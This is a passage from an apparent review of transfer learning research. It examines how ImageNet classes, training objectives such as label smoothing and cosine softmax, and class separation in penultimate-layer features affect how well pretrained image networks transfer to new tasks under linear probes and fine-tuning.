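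Other classes lowered accuracy, and dropping the most harmful ones raised it from 81.2% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 87.6% on pets. These are the best results over different numbers of removed classes, so they may slightly overstate the gains. Huh and colleagues had seen something similar when they divided ImageNet into living things and objects. When they retrained only the last layer, a network pretrained on one half did better on that half than a network pretrained on everything.

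Classes that don't match the target task also matter. Jain and colleagues also pretrained only on hand-picked sets of relevant classes. This worked on pets (87.2%), but accuracy fell from 39.6% with the full ImageNet to 21.7% on cars, and from 38.4% to 26.7% on birds. Part of the loss must come from having far fewer images, but the frozen features for cars evidently depend a lot on pictures of other things.

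### A theory for two-layer networks

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical analysis to describe the role of resemblance more precisely in a very simple network with two layers. For an input x, the first layer computes the features F(x) = σ(Wᵀx), where W is a matrix of weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The second layer turns the features into class scores.

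The analysis relies on several assumptions:

- W starts out random and changes by a single step of gradient descent, with a squared-error objective in place of softmax.
- The K-class problem becomes a set of contests between pairs of classes. Each pair i, j has its own random output weights a_ij.
- The number of training examples, the size of the input and the number of features all grow towards infinity in fixed proportion.
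- The inputs of each class follow a sub-Gaussian distribution, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer. Each class can have a different average.

Under these assumptions the training step changes W almost entirely along a small set of directions. When the classes are equally large, the direction for classes i and j is

β_ij = (x̄_i − x̄_j) / K

where x̄_i is the average training input of class i. It points from the average of one class to the average of the other. The features of a new input x are then the sum of a part left over from the random starting weights, a part that comes from training, and a negligible remainder. To leading order, the trained part is

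s(x) ≈ c² Σ (β_ij · x) a_ij

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes and c is a constant that depends on σ. Training therefore affects the features of x only through the products β_ij · x. If two new images have the same product with every β_ij, the trained part is identical for both, and only the random part can tell them apart.

Yoo and colleagues then take a network trained on two classes and ask what happens to new classes. Let μ be the average input of a new class. The further β · μ is from zero, the more strongly the features of that class point the same way, which they call cohesion. Two new classes become easier to separate if their values of β · μ have opposite signs, and harder if the signs are the same. So similarity to the training classes helps as long as the new classes resemble different training classes. They derive exact formulas for cohesion and separability, but they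 find these trends by evaluating the formulas numerically and leave a general proof open.

This would fit the results on cars. Two models of sports car both resemble ImageNet's sports car class, so training on ImageNet would tend to give them similar features.

The theory covers a much simpler case than a real ImageNet network, which has dozens of layers and trains for many thousands of steps. It covers only one training step, which is too early for neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. Cohesion, as Yoo and colleagues define it, is the squared length of a class's average feature vector, so it doesn't measure how widely the features scatter around that average.

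Their experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 support the general idea that related training classes help. They trained the networks on cars, birds, products or clothing, then tested how often the nearest neighbour of a picture from an unseen class belonged to the same class. Training on the matching subject gave the better result in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding a sample of all ImageNet classes had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. These experiments can't confirm the formulas for networks this deep.

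### What remains confounded

The three explanations seem to matter in different circumstances. Better architectures explain much of the relation on large datasets, where the correlation is 0.86 even without ImageNet weights. On small datasets such as PASCAL VOC, the weights are essential, which supports the better-features explanation. The test with the PASCAL classes removed suggests that those features don't require shared labels. The class-removal experiments and the weak results of linear probes on cars indicate that resemblance matters most for frozen features. The two-layer theory also supports the resemblance explanation, but it doesn't compare architectures, so it doesn't show why a more accurate one would transfer better.

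Some of the apparent improvement in features could come from size. The 16 backbones produce between 1,024 and 4,032 features per picture, and a linear probe can do better with more features. The number of features can't fully explain the results, because the best frozen features come from Inception-ResNet v2, which produces only 1,536. But the more accurate networks also tend to have more weights and larger input images, and comparing the 16 networks can't separate these effects. Huh and colleagues kept the network fixed while ImageNet accuracy changed, but they changed the pretraining data, so their results don't show what a better architecture adds.

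The studies that removed classes show how ImageNet's content affects the level of transfer accuracy, whereas the correlation of 0.99 describes how the networks rank. To connect the two findings, someone would have to pretrain all 16 architectures on ImageNet without the new task's classes and check whether the more accurate ones still transferred better.

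## Which ways of raising ImageNet accuracy make frozen features worse?

Published weights gave the first sign that training could matter as much as architecture. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted linear probes to the released versions of their 16 networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was only 0.37. If the two were unrelated, 16 networks would still show a correlation at least that strong about 16% of the time. ResNet-152 had the best frozen features, although its released version scored 76.8% on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for Inception-ResNet v2 and 82.7% for NASNet-A Large. The other ResNets and the DenseNets also transferred better than their ImageNet accuracy suggested.

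Retraining all 16 networks with one recipe raised the correlation to 0.99 and also improved the features. Linear probes did better on the retrained network in 162 of 192 pairs of network and dataset, and only MobileNet v1 didn't improve on average. Inception-ResNet v2 went from behind ResNet-152 to first place, with average odds of a correct answer about 26% higher than those of the best released network. Something in its original training had made its features worse without lowering its ImageNet accuracy, which was 80.4% before retraining and 80.3% after.

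### Four settings in the Inception recipe

Kornblith and colleagues traced the worse frozen features to four choices in the standard recipe for Inception networks, which the designers of several other networks had copied. People training ResNets and DenseNets usually didn't make these choices.

One choice concerns batch normalisation, a step that keeps the values in each feature map on a steady scale during training. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a map's values over the current batch of images, the step replaces each value x with

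y = γ · (x − m) / s + β

where the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The Inception recipe leaves out γ. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that restoring it may help because it changes the effective learning rate, but they did not test this.

Label smoothing changes the targets that the network trains towards. The ordinary target t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the new target is

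t′_k = (1 − α) · t_k + α / K

and training minimises −Σ t′_k log p_k. For ImageNet with α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.9001 and each of the 999 wrong classes gets 0.0001. With ordinary targets, the network can always reduce its loss a little more by pushing the correct logit further above the rest. With smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and a larger gap makes it worse.

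Dropout randomly sets some of the penultimate-layer features to zero at each training step, so the classification layer can't rely too heavily on any one of them. An auxiliary classifier is a second classification layer attached partway through the network, whose loss is added to the total during training. Its inventors wanted to give the earlier layers a stronger training signal, and later thought it also worked as a regulariser.

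Kornblith and colleagues started from the full Inception recipe, added the scale parameter, then removed label smoothing, dropout and the auxiliary classifier one after another. Together, the changes moved most networks' ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they raised average linear-probe accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and the best ImageNet network under the improved recipe. The pattern was similar on nearly all of the 12 datasets. Because the changes always came in the same order, the experiment measures their total effect reliably but the effect of each one less reliably.

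The regularisers raised ImageNet accuracy more for the largest networks. Label smoothing, dropout and an auxiliary classifier together raised Inception-ResNet v2 from 80.3% to 81.4%. The same three plus drop path, which randomly switches off some of the network's connections during training, raised NASNet-A Large from 80.8% to 82.5%. Anyone competing for the top ImageNet score therefore had good reason to use them.

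Regularised networks often train for longer, so their features might be worse because they have had more time to specialise in ImageNet. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues saved a copy of Inception v4 every 12 passes through the training data and fitted probes to each copy. When training used more regularisers, earlier copies typically had better features than the copy with the highest ImageNet accuracy. But on most datasets the best copy trained without regularisers beat every copy trained with them, so stopping early recovers only part of the lost feature quality.

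### Nine objectives for one network

The Inception experiments covered only a few regularisers, with one training run per network and setting. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight times each. For each objective, they used about 50,000 held-out training images to choose the length of training and nearly all the other settings.

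The nine objectives were:

- **Softmax cross-entropy**, the usual objective, minimises −log p for the correct class.
- **Label smoothing** and **dropout** are two of the regularisers from the Inception recipe.
- **A stronger last-layer penalty** adds an extra cost for large weights in the classification layer.
- **Logit penalty** adds a cost proportional to the sum of the squared logits.
- **Logit normalisation** rescales the list of 1,000 logits to a fixed length before the softmax.
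- **Cosine softmax** rescales both the features and each class's weights to length one, so that each score depends on the angle between them, apart from a constant for each class.
- **Sigmoid cross-entropy** treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.
- **Squared error** pushes the correct logit towards a fixed target (60 in this study) and all the others towards zero.

Some of these are conventional regularisers and others are different loss functions. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues don't distinguish sharply between the two, because many regularisers are equivalent to an extra term in the loss.

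They then fitted linear probes on eight of the 12 datasets from the earlier study, and separately fine-tuned the networks on the same eight. The table shows percentage accuracies for linear probes on four of the datasets, and for fine-tuning on scenes (SUN397) and on average.

| Objective | ImageNet | Food, probe | Scenes, probe | Cars, probe | Pets, probe | Scenes, fine-tuned | Average of 8, fine-tuned |
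|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 63.6 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 72.6 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 63.9 | 86.4 |
| Stronger last-layer penalty | 77.7 | 70.6 | 60.1 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 64.5 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
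| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 66.3 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 58.3 | 85.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 56.9 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 61.0 | 85.6 |

Softmax has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine training objectives, and every alternative except squared error beats it by a statistically significant margin. Yet softmax features give the most accurate linear probe on seven of the eight transfer datasets, counting a tie with sigmoid on the scenes dataset. Label smoothing, one of the milder changes, raises the odds of a correct answer by about 3% on ImageNet but lowers them by about 20% on the cars dataset.

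The damage can be larger than any difference between architectures. With cosine softmax, ResNet-50 gets 36.7% on cars, while the worst of the 16 architectures in the earlier study got 49.8%. On food it gets 62.0%, also below the worst of the 16. Yet its ImageNet accuracy is six points higher than that of MobileNet v2, the weakest of those networks. The size of the ImageNet gain also doesn't predict how much transfer accuracy falls. Sigmoid and cosine softmax both reach 77.9% on ImageNet, but their probe accuracies on cars differ by 19 points.

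The alternatives also did better than softmax on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes, so their advantage doesn't come only from tuning to the ImageNet validation set. Softmax scored 65.0% there, and the others scored between 65.3% and 65.9%. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, cosine softmax scored 24.8% and softmax 21.8%. These networks are better at recognising the 1,000 classes, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but worse at telling other classes apart. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues connect this weakness to how tightly the features of each ImageNet class cluster together.

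Several further checks gave much the same result:

- **A different classifier.** A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the training pictures with the most similar features, also did best with softmax on most datasets. Label smoothing was slightly ahead on birds and scenes, though, and clearly ahead on pets.
- **A different architecture.** With Inception v3, cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9%, but lowered the linear probe on cars from 64.4% to 38.0% and on flowers from 94.0% to 75.2%.
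- **Very different pictures.** Kornblith, Chen and colleagues fitted probes to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and tested them on 22,431 images. Softmax features were significantly better than all the others on four conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

The regularisers also seem to raise ImageNet accuracy in similar ways, because combining them brought almost no further gain. For example, adding dropout to label smoothing left accuracy on held-out images at 80.4% at best, the same as with label smoothing alone. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen changes to the training pictures, did add to the other gains, raising softmax from 77.0% to 77.7% and sigmoid from 77.9% to 78.5%. This gain probably has a different cause, so a network trained with stronger augmentation need not have the same weakness. The comparison of frozen features can't settle this, because it covered only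 the nine objectives with ordinary augmentation.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Fine-tuning removes most of these differences. The average over the eight datasets ranges from 85.1% to 86.4%. On cars, the softmax and cosine softmax networks both reach 91.3%, although their linear probes differed by almost 24 points in accuracy. The best averages are 0.2 points above softmax, which is not statistically significant. So after fine-tuning, the objectives that improve ImageNet accuracy do little harm on average, but their ImageNet gains don't transfer.

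The average hides a large gap on scenes, where softmax gets 63.4% after fine-tuning, logit normalisation 58.3% and cosine softmax 56.9%. This one dataset accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.1 points by which cosine softmax trails softmax on average. One reason might be that fine-tuning adds little on scenes, so networks largely keep the faults their features started with. It raises softmax only from 62.0% to 63.4%, and cosine softmax from 55.0% to 56.9%. But it raises the squared-error network from 39.9% to 61.0%, so this can't be the full explanation.

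Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether regularisers used in pretraining should be kept on during fine-tuning, using Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2. When they turned the regularisers off for fine-tuning, pretraining with them had no clear benefit. When they kept them on, dropout and the auxiliary classifier sometimes helped. The auxiliary classifier clearly improved Inception-ResNet v2, while for Inception v4 it helped on food, aircraft, pets and PASCAL VOC and hurt on CIFAR-100, textures and flowers. It may therefore help by regularising training on the new task, not by producing better weights on ImageNet. Label smoothing made fine-tuned networks slightly worse even when both stages used it.

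How a network was regularised matters much less for fine-tuning than for frozen features, though results on scenes are a reason to try more than one set of weights.

### Weight decay and pets

Not every regulariser involves this trade-off. All 16 networks were trained with weight decay, and when Kornblith and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell substantially on ImageNet and on every transfer dataset except aircraft. Advice to pretrain without regularisation would therefore be too broad, since even the networks with the best frozen features were trained with weight decay and random crops and flips of the images.

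The pets dataset is a different kind of exception. Five of the eight alternatives to softmax gave a better linear probe there, with label smoothing scoring 92.9% against softmax's 92.0%. Pets was also the only one of the 12 datasets on which the best retrained network in the earlier study did not beat the best released one. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues offer the explanation that 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes, so being better at ImageNet's own classes helps on pets. An ImageNet classifier that has never trained on pets gets 71.2% of the pets test pictures right if each ImageNet class is matched to a breed. The same method gets 4.0% on cars, where no classes match.

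Softmax still gives the best probe on CIFAR-10, at 92.4% against 91.7% for sigmoid, even though nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes correspond to ImageNet classes. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so even familiar objects look quite different from their ImageNet counterparts.

### Newer training recipes

Recipes for training the same architecture have become much more elaborate since these studies. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy to 80.4% without changing the architecture, compared with 76.1% for PyTorch's older weights. This 4.3-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points gained by moving from ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-152 in the matched comparison of architectures.

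Their best recipe, A1, makes 600 passes through ImageNet, compared with 90 for the older weights. It uses label smoothing with α = 0.1 and sigmoid cross-entropy, both of which made frozen features worse in the controlled comparison. It also skips some layers at random during training and applies much stronger augmentation, including Mixup, which blends two pictures pixel by pixel, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. For the combined pictures, A1 counts the classes of both originals as correct.

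PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.130% and 80.858%. Its documentation lists the second, newer set as the "best available", so users may get it without looking for it, but it is not necessarily better for frozen features.

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, tested the A1 weights as frozen features on 13 tasks, including aircraft, cars, textures, satellite images and five sets of classes from the full ImageNet database that are missing from the usual 1,000. A1 had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the existing ResNet-50s they compared, but its features transferred less well than those of DINO, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels whose ImageNet accuracy is several points lower. They also trained a supervised network that matched A1 on ImageNet and transferred better, so A1's ImageNet accuracy can be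 reached without its weaker transfer. These tests can't show which parts of A1's recipe weaken its features, because the recipe changes so many things at once.

There is better evidence on multi-crop training, a kind of augmentation in which the network sees several small pieces of each picture along with a larger one. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with cosine softmax, then trained it again with eight small crops added to each large one. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.7%, and average log odds on the 13 tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 20% on ImageNet and 16% on the other tasks, so most of the gain carried over, much as it does with a better architecture. They trained each version only once, and both used an objective that is bad for transfer, so the exact figures may not hold for other recipes. Training for 800 passes instead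 of 100, with one crop per picture, brought no significant gain.

The evidence on mixup and CutMix is less clear. Both raise ImageNet accuracy. In *CutMix* (2019), which introduced that method, ResNet-50's best score during training was 78.6% with CutMix and 77.4% with mixup. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) compared 31 networks on classes from the ImageNet database that they had not trained on, grouped into sets increasingly distant in meaning from the 1,000 training classes. According to NAVER LABS Europe's project page, the networks included ResNet-50s trained with mixup and with CutMix. Sariyildiz and colleagues cite this comparison, together with the nine-objective study, as evidence that label smoothing, dropout and CutMix make features less transferable.

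After fine-tuning, the effects of mixing pictures vary by dataset. In *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning*, Cascante-Bonilla, Sekhon and Qi (2021) pretrained ResNet-50 with CutMix, with Mixup and with neither. CutMix raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.4%. It also raised fine-tuned accuracy on food from 87.7% to 88.0% and on a set of 200 bird species from 76.3% to 77.8%, but lowered it on scenes from 60.4% to 58.5%. Mixup gave a larger gain on birds, to 78.9%, and made almost no difference on scenes. The scene dataset has 19,850 test pictures, so the drop with CutMix is too large to come from the choice of test pictures alone. Cosine softmax also did badly on this dataset after fine-tuning, though nobody has shown that the two results have the same cause.

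## What do these training choices do to the features?

The regularisers and loss functions that weaken frozen features all pull together the penultimate-layer features of images from the same ImageNet class, relative to the distance between images in general. This makes the 1,000 classes easier to tell apart, but it also shrinks the differences between images within a class, which a new task may depend on.

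### An index of class separation

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in the networks they had trained with nine different objectives. Their index uses the cosine distance between two images, which is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of features when each list is treated as an arrow from the origin. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The index is

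R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average distance between any two images. Every class has equal weight, and both averages include each image paired with itself. R² is 0 if images of one class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if all the images of a class point in exactly the same direction. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between the class averages, once every feature list has been scaled to length one and as long as the classes are equally large.

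Two classes with two images each are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network has only two features, so that the arrows lie in a plane. One class is centred on 0° and the other on 90°, and the two images of each class lie 30° either side of the centre. Images of the same class are then 60° apart, which is a cosine distance of 0.50. Averaging in the zero distances from each image to itself gives d_within = 0.25. The distances between images of different classes average exactly 1, and half of all pairings are of that kind, so d_total = 0.625 and

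R² = 1 − 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.60

If the images lie only 10° either side of the centre, d_within falls to 0.03 and d_total to 0.515, and R² rises to 0.94.

Now suppose that a new task requires telling apart the two images of one class. Their cosine distance is 0.50 in the first arrangement but only 0.06 in the second. A linear probe can still separate them in the second, but it needs larger weights. If both arrows have length one, the straight-line distance between their tips shrinks from 1.00 to 0.35, so the weights have to be 2.9 times as large to produce the same difference in scores, and the penalty on squared weights becomes 8.3 times as large. Weakening the penalty would allow such weights but could cause overfitting.

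### Separation under nine objectives

The table gives the measured index, R², for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet training images. The last column converts R² into the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class averages, which is 1/R² − 1.

| Objective | R² | Within-class / between-class variance |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 1.87 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 1.38 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 1.34 |
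| Dropout | 0.461 | 1.17 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 0.93 |
| Stronger last-layer penalty | 0.572 | 0.75 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 0.66 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 0.56 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 0.18 |

Features vary almost twice as much within classes as between them with ordinary softmax, but less than a fifth as much with squared error. Objectives that separate classes more tend to produce worse frozen features. Over the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average linear-probe accuracy is −0.93 (p = 0.002). The main exception is logit normalisation, which transfers worse than the two penalties below it in the table although its classes are less separated.

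The result doesn't depend much on the network or the distance measure. Inception v3 gives similar values, from 0.356 for softmax to 0.838 for squared error. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance changes most of the values only slightly, although it brings label smoothing (0.366) much closer to softmax (0.337). Training length doesn't explain the differences between objectives either. Softmax trained for the fewest passes through the data, but the differences appear early in training. With softmax, separation peaks after 32 passes and then falls, while with the other objectives it is highest at the end.

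### How label smoothing tightens the clusters

For label smoothing, there is a simple geometric account of why this happens. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, treat the last layer's list of weights for a class, w_k, as a template for that class. The squared distance between an image's features h and the template is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_k · h + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually similar across classes, so a high logit w_k · h means that the features are close to the template for class k. Ordinary softmax lets the logits for the wrong classes differ from one another. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small target, so its loss is lowest when the features are close to the correct template and equally far from all the others. This restricts where images of that class can lie much more than ordinary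 softmax does.

Müller and colleagues plotted the features of an Inception v4 network for toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). Without label smoothing, the features of the poodle photographs spread towards the tench cluster to varying degrees, so they recorded how much each poodle resembled a tench. With label smoothing, this information almost disappeared, although the two networks had practically the same ImageNet accuracy.

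An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that information about how an image resembles other classes is useful. In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger teacher, including those of wrong classes. As with transfer, the better classifier was less useful to a second network. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

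Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, puts the argument in terms of information theory. An information bottleneck is a summary T of the input X that keeps as much information as possible about the label Y, subject to a limit r on how much it keeps about the input:

maximise I(T; Y) subject to I(X; T) ≤ r

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Kudo proves that label smoothing can reach the best solutions to this problem if the network is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. The proof covers the network's class probabilities, not its penultimate features, so it only indirectly supports the explanation of poor transfer.

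Discarding information can also help. Kudo mentions a network that learned to tell cows from camels partly by the colour of the background, since cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that ignores the background is better at recognising a cow on a beach, but its features would work poorly for recognising scenes.

### Changing only the temperature

The nine objectives differ in many ways, so a correlation among them is weak evidence that class separation itself is responsible. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues therefore also varied a single setting within one objective, cosine softmax. Its logits are

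z_k = cos(h, w_k) / τ + b_k

where cos(h, w_k) is the cosine of the angle between the features and the weights for class k, and τ is the temperature. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the temperature limits how far apart the logits can be.

A higher temperature should make the clusters tighter, because it leaves less room for images of the same class to differ. For the correct class to have a probability of 99% when the other 999 classes have equal logits, its logit must exceed theirs by log(999 × 99), or about 11.5. Leaving out the constants b_k, its cosine must then exceed theirs by 11.5τ, which is 0.115 at a temperature of 0.01, 0.575 at 0.05 and 0.92 at 0.08. If the features are perpendicular to the weights of all the wrong classes, they can point anywhere within 83° of the correct class's weights at a temperature of 0.01, but only within 55° at 0.05 and 23° at 0.08.

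The measurements agree. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, class separation and linear-probe accuracy on four of the eight transfer datasets.

| Temperature | ImageNet (%) | R² | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Flowers (%) | Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 57.2 | 62.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 87.4 | 92.3 |
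| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 50.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 | 91.7 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 47.6 | 38.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 35.5 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 improves ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but lowers linear probe accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. This is the strongest evidence for the link between separation and transfer, because the architecture, the training images and the form of the loss stay the same. Probe accuracy falls with each increase in separation on every dataset except pets.

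Above a temperature of 0.04, ImageNet accuracy stays flat while separation keeps rising and transfer keeps falling. Between 0.04 and 0.08, the probe on cars loses another 19 points. ImageNet accuracy is therefore no help in choosing among these temperatures, although their frozen features differ greatly.

The experiment also shows that features trained with another loss can transfer better than those trained with ordinary softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, cosine softmax gives higher probe accuracy than ordinary softmax on cars (62.9% against 60.3%) and birds (57.2% against 55.4%), even though its ImageNet accuracy is two points lower.

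### Better features for ImageNet's own classes

Tightly clustered features could be worse for everything except the classifier they were trained with. To test this, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues discarded each network's last layer and trained a new one on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained it on 40,000 of the validation images, 40 per class, because the backbone had not been trained on them, and tested it on the other 10,000.

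The order of the objectives reversed, with softmax features giving the worst result and features with greater class separation doing substantially better. The more separated the classes, the closer the new layer came to the original layer's accuracy. Separated features are therefore not bad in general. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues describe them as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

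Tight clusters help here because, with only 40 images per class, they make the estimate of each class's average more accurate. If the features of a class have variance σ² around their average, the average of n images has an error variance of σ²/n. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1.87 for softmax and 0.56 for cosine softmax, so by this rough measure softmax needs more than three times as many images to estimate the class averages equally well relative to the distances between them.

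The same reasoning fits the results on pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. For most breeds, the linear probe relearns distinctions that the backbone was already trained to make. In the temperature experiment, accuracy on pets is highest at a temperature of 0.03, where the classes are moderately separated, and is three points lower at 0.08. Too much separation may still hurt because the other 12 breeds don't correspond to any ImageNet class, but nobody has tested the two groups of breeds separately.

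### Which layers change

The objectives barely affect accuracy after fine-tuning on most datasets, apparently because of which layers they change. Checking this requires comparing layers between networks. Comparing individual features doesn't work, because feature 17 might respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) solves this problem by comparing images instead of features. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. It starts by measuring how similar each pair of images is according to the first network's features, which gives a table with one row and one column per image. The second network gives another such table for the same images, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

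CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

K_ij is the dot product of the features of images i and j in the first network, after subtracting the average of each feature, and L_ij is the same quantity in the second network. The sums run over all pairs of images. The result is 1 if the tables K and L are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all the features, or multiplying them all by a constant, does not change the result.

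Kornblith, Chen and colleagues applied CKA to 18 ResNet-50s, two trained with each objective. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of layers, and corresponding blocks were highly similar across objectives until around block 13, where consistent differences began.

The sparsity of the features, or how many of them are zero, shows a similar pattern. Each block ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The share of non-zero values was much the same for all objectives in the first three of the network's four stages, but differed greatly in the last stage and the penultimate layer. With softmax, 92.8% of the penultimate features were non-zero, or about 1,900 of the 2,048 for a typical image. With logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error, under 25% were.

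*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found that networks trained on handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels or with label smoothing had sparser penultimate layers, in which most features responded mainly to one digit. Features tied to single classes help a network recognise those classes, but give it fewer useful properties to combine when recognising a new one. It is less certain that ImageNet networks follow the same pattern, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much more varied pictures.

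It is unwise to rely on CKA alone. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single image's features far enough away can sharply lower CKA even if everything else stays the same. They also changed CKA's value greatly without noticeably changing what the network did. They cite earlier work in which CKA stayed high even after researchers removed small variations that a linear probe needed.

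In the two-class example, the arrangements with R² of 0.60 and 0.94 have a CKA of 0.86 with each other, although the distance between images of the same class differs by a factor of eight. High similarity in the early blocks therefore doesn't prove that those blocks are interchangeable. But sparsity, a very different measurement, also differs mainly near the end of the network, so the general pattern is probably right.

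### Why fine-tuning removes most of the damage

Fine-tuning changes the last layers most. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared a ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. CKA between the two versions was 0.62 at the first layer, then 0.46, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.05 at the ends of the four stages, so almost nothing of the original pattern of similarities remained in the last stage. Two copies fine-tuned from the same weights had a CKA with each other of 0.67 at the first layer but only 0.16 at the end of the last stage.

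X-rays look very different from ImageNet photographs, so this may be an extreme case. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on their eight datasets and again found larger changes in later layers, though the amount of change varied greatly between datasets. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports the same tendency, and that with more data the changes extend into earlier layers.

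Together, these findings explain why the choice of objective matters so little after fine-tuning. Networks trained with different objectives have similar early layers, which fine-tuning mostly keeps, and different late layers, which it mostly rewrites. The objective matters more for a linear probe, which depends entirely on the penultimate layer, where the differences are largest.

The explanation doesn't account for the large gap between softmax and cosine softmax that remains on scenes after fine-tuning. Perhaps the objectives also affect earlier layers in ways that CKA doesn't detect.

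It is also less reassuring for people with little data. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) notes that practitioners often freeze the pretrained layers when the new dataset is small, because training so many weights on few examples risks overfitting. The pretraining objective matters most when these layers are frozen.

### Is class separation the cause?

The temperature experiment rules out many other explanations, but it varies the temperature rather than the separation itself. Lowering the temperature also makes the gradients larger, for example. Training was unstable below 0.05, so Kornblith, Chen and colleagues multiplied the loss by the temperature to compensate. They found the same relationships at 0.05 and above without this correction, so the correction probably did not produce the result.

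Most of the difference in transfer between cosine softmax and ordinary softmax disappears when their separation (R²) is nearly the same. At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has an R² of 0.358, against 0.349 for ordinary softmax, and both reach 77.0% on ImageNet. Its linear probes come within three points of ordinary softmax's on all eight datasets. At a temperature of 0.05, they trail by more than 20 points on cars.

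Something besides the average tightness of the clusters must affect transfer. Cosine softmax at 0.04 and ordinary softmax with a stronger last-layer penalty have almost the same separation (0.562 and 0.572) and ImageNet accuracy (77.6% and 77.7%). But cosine softmax reaches only 45.1% on cars and 82.2% on flowers, while ordinary softmax with the stronger penalty reaches 50.3% and 89.8%.

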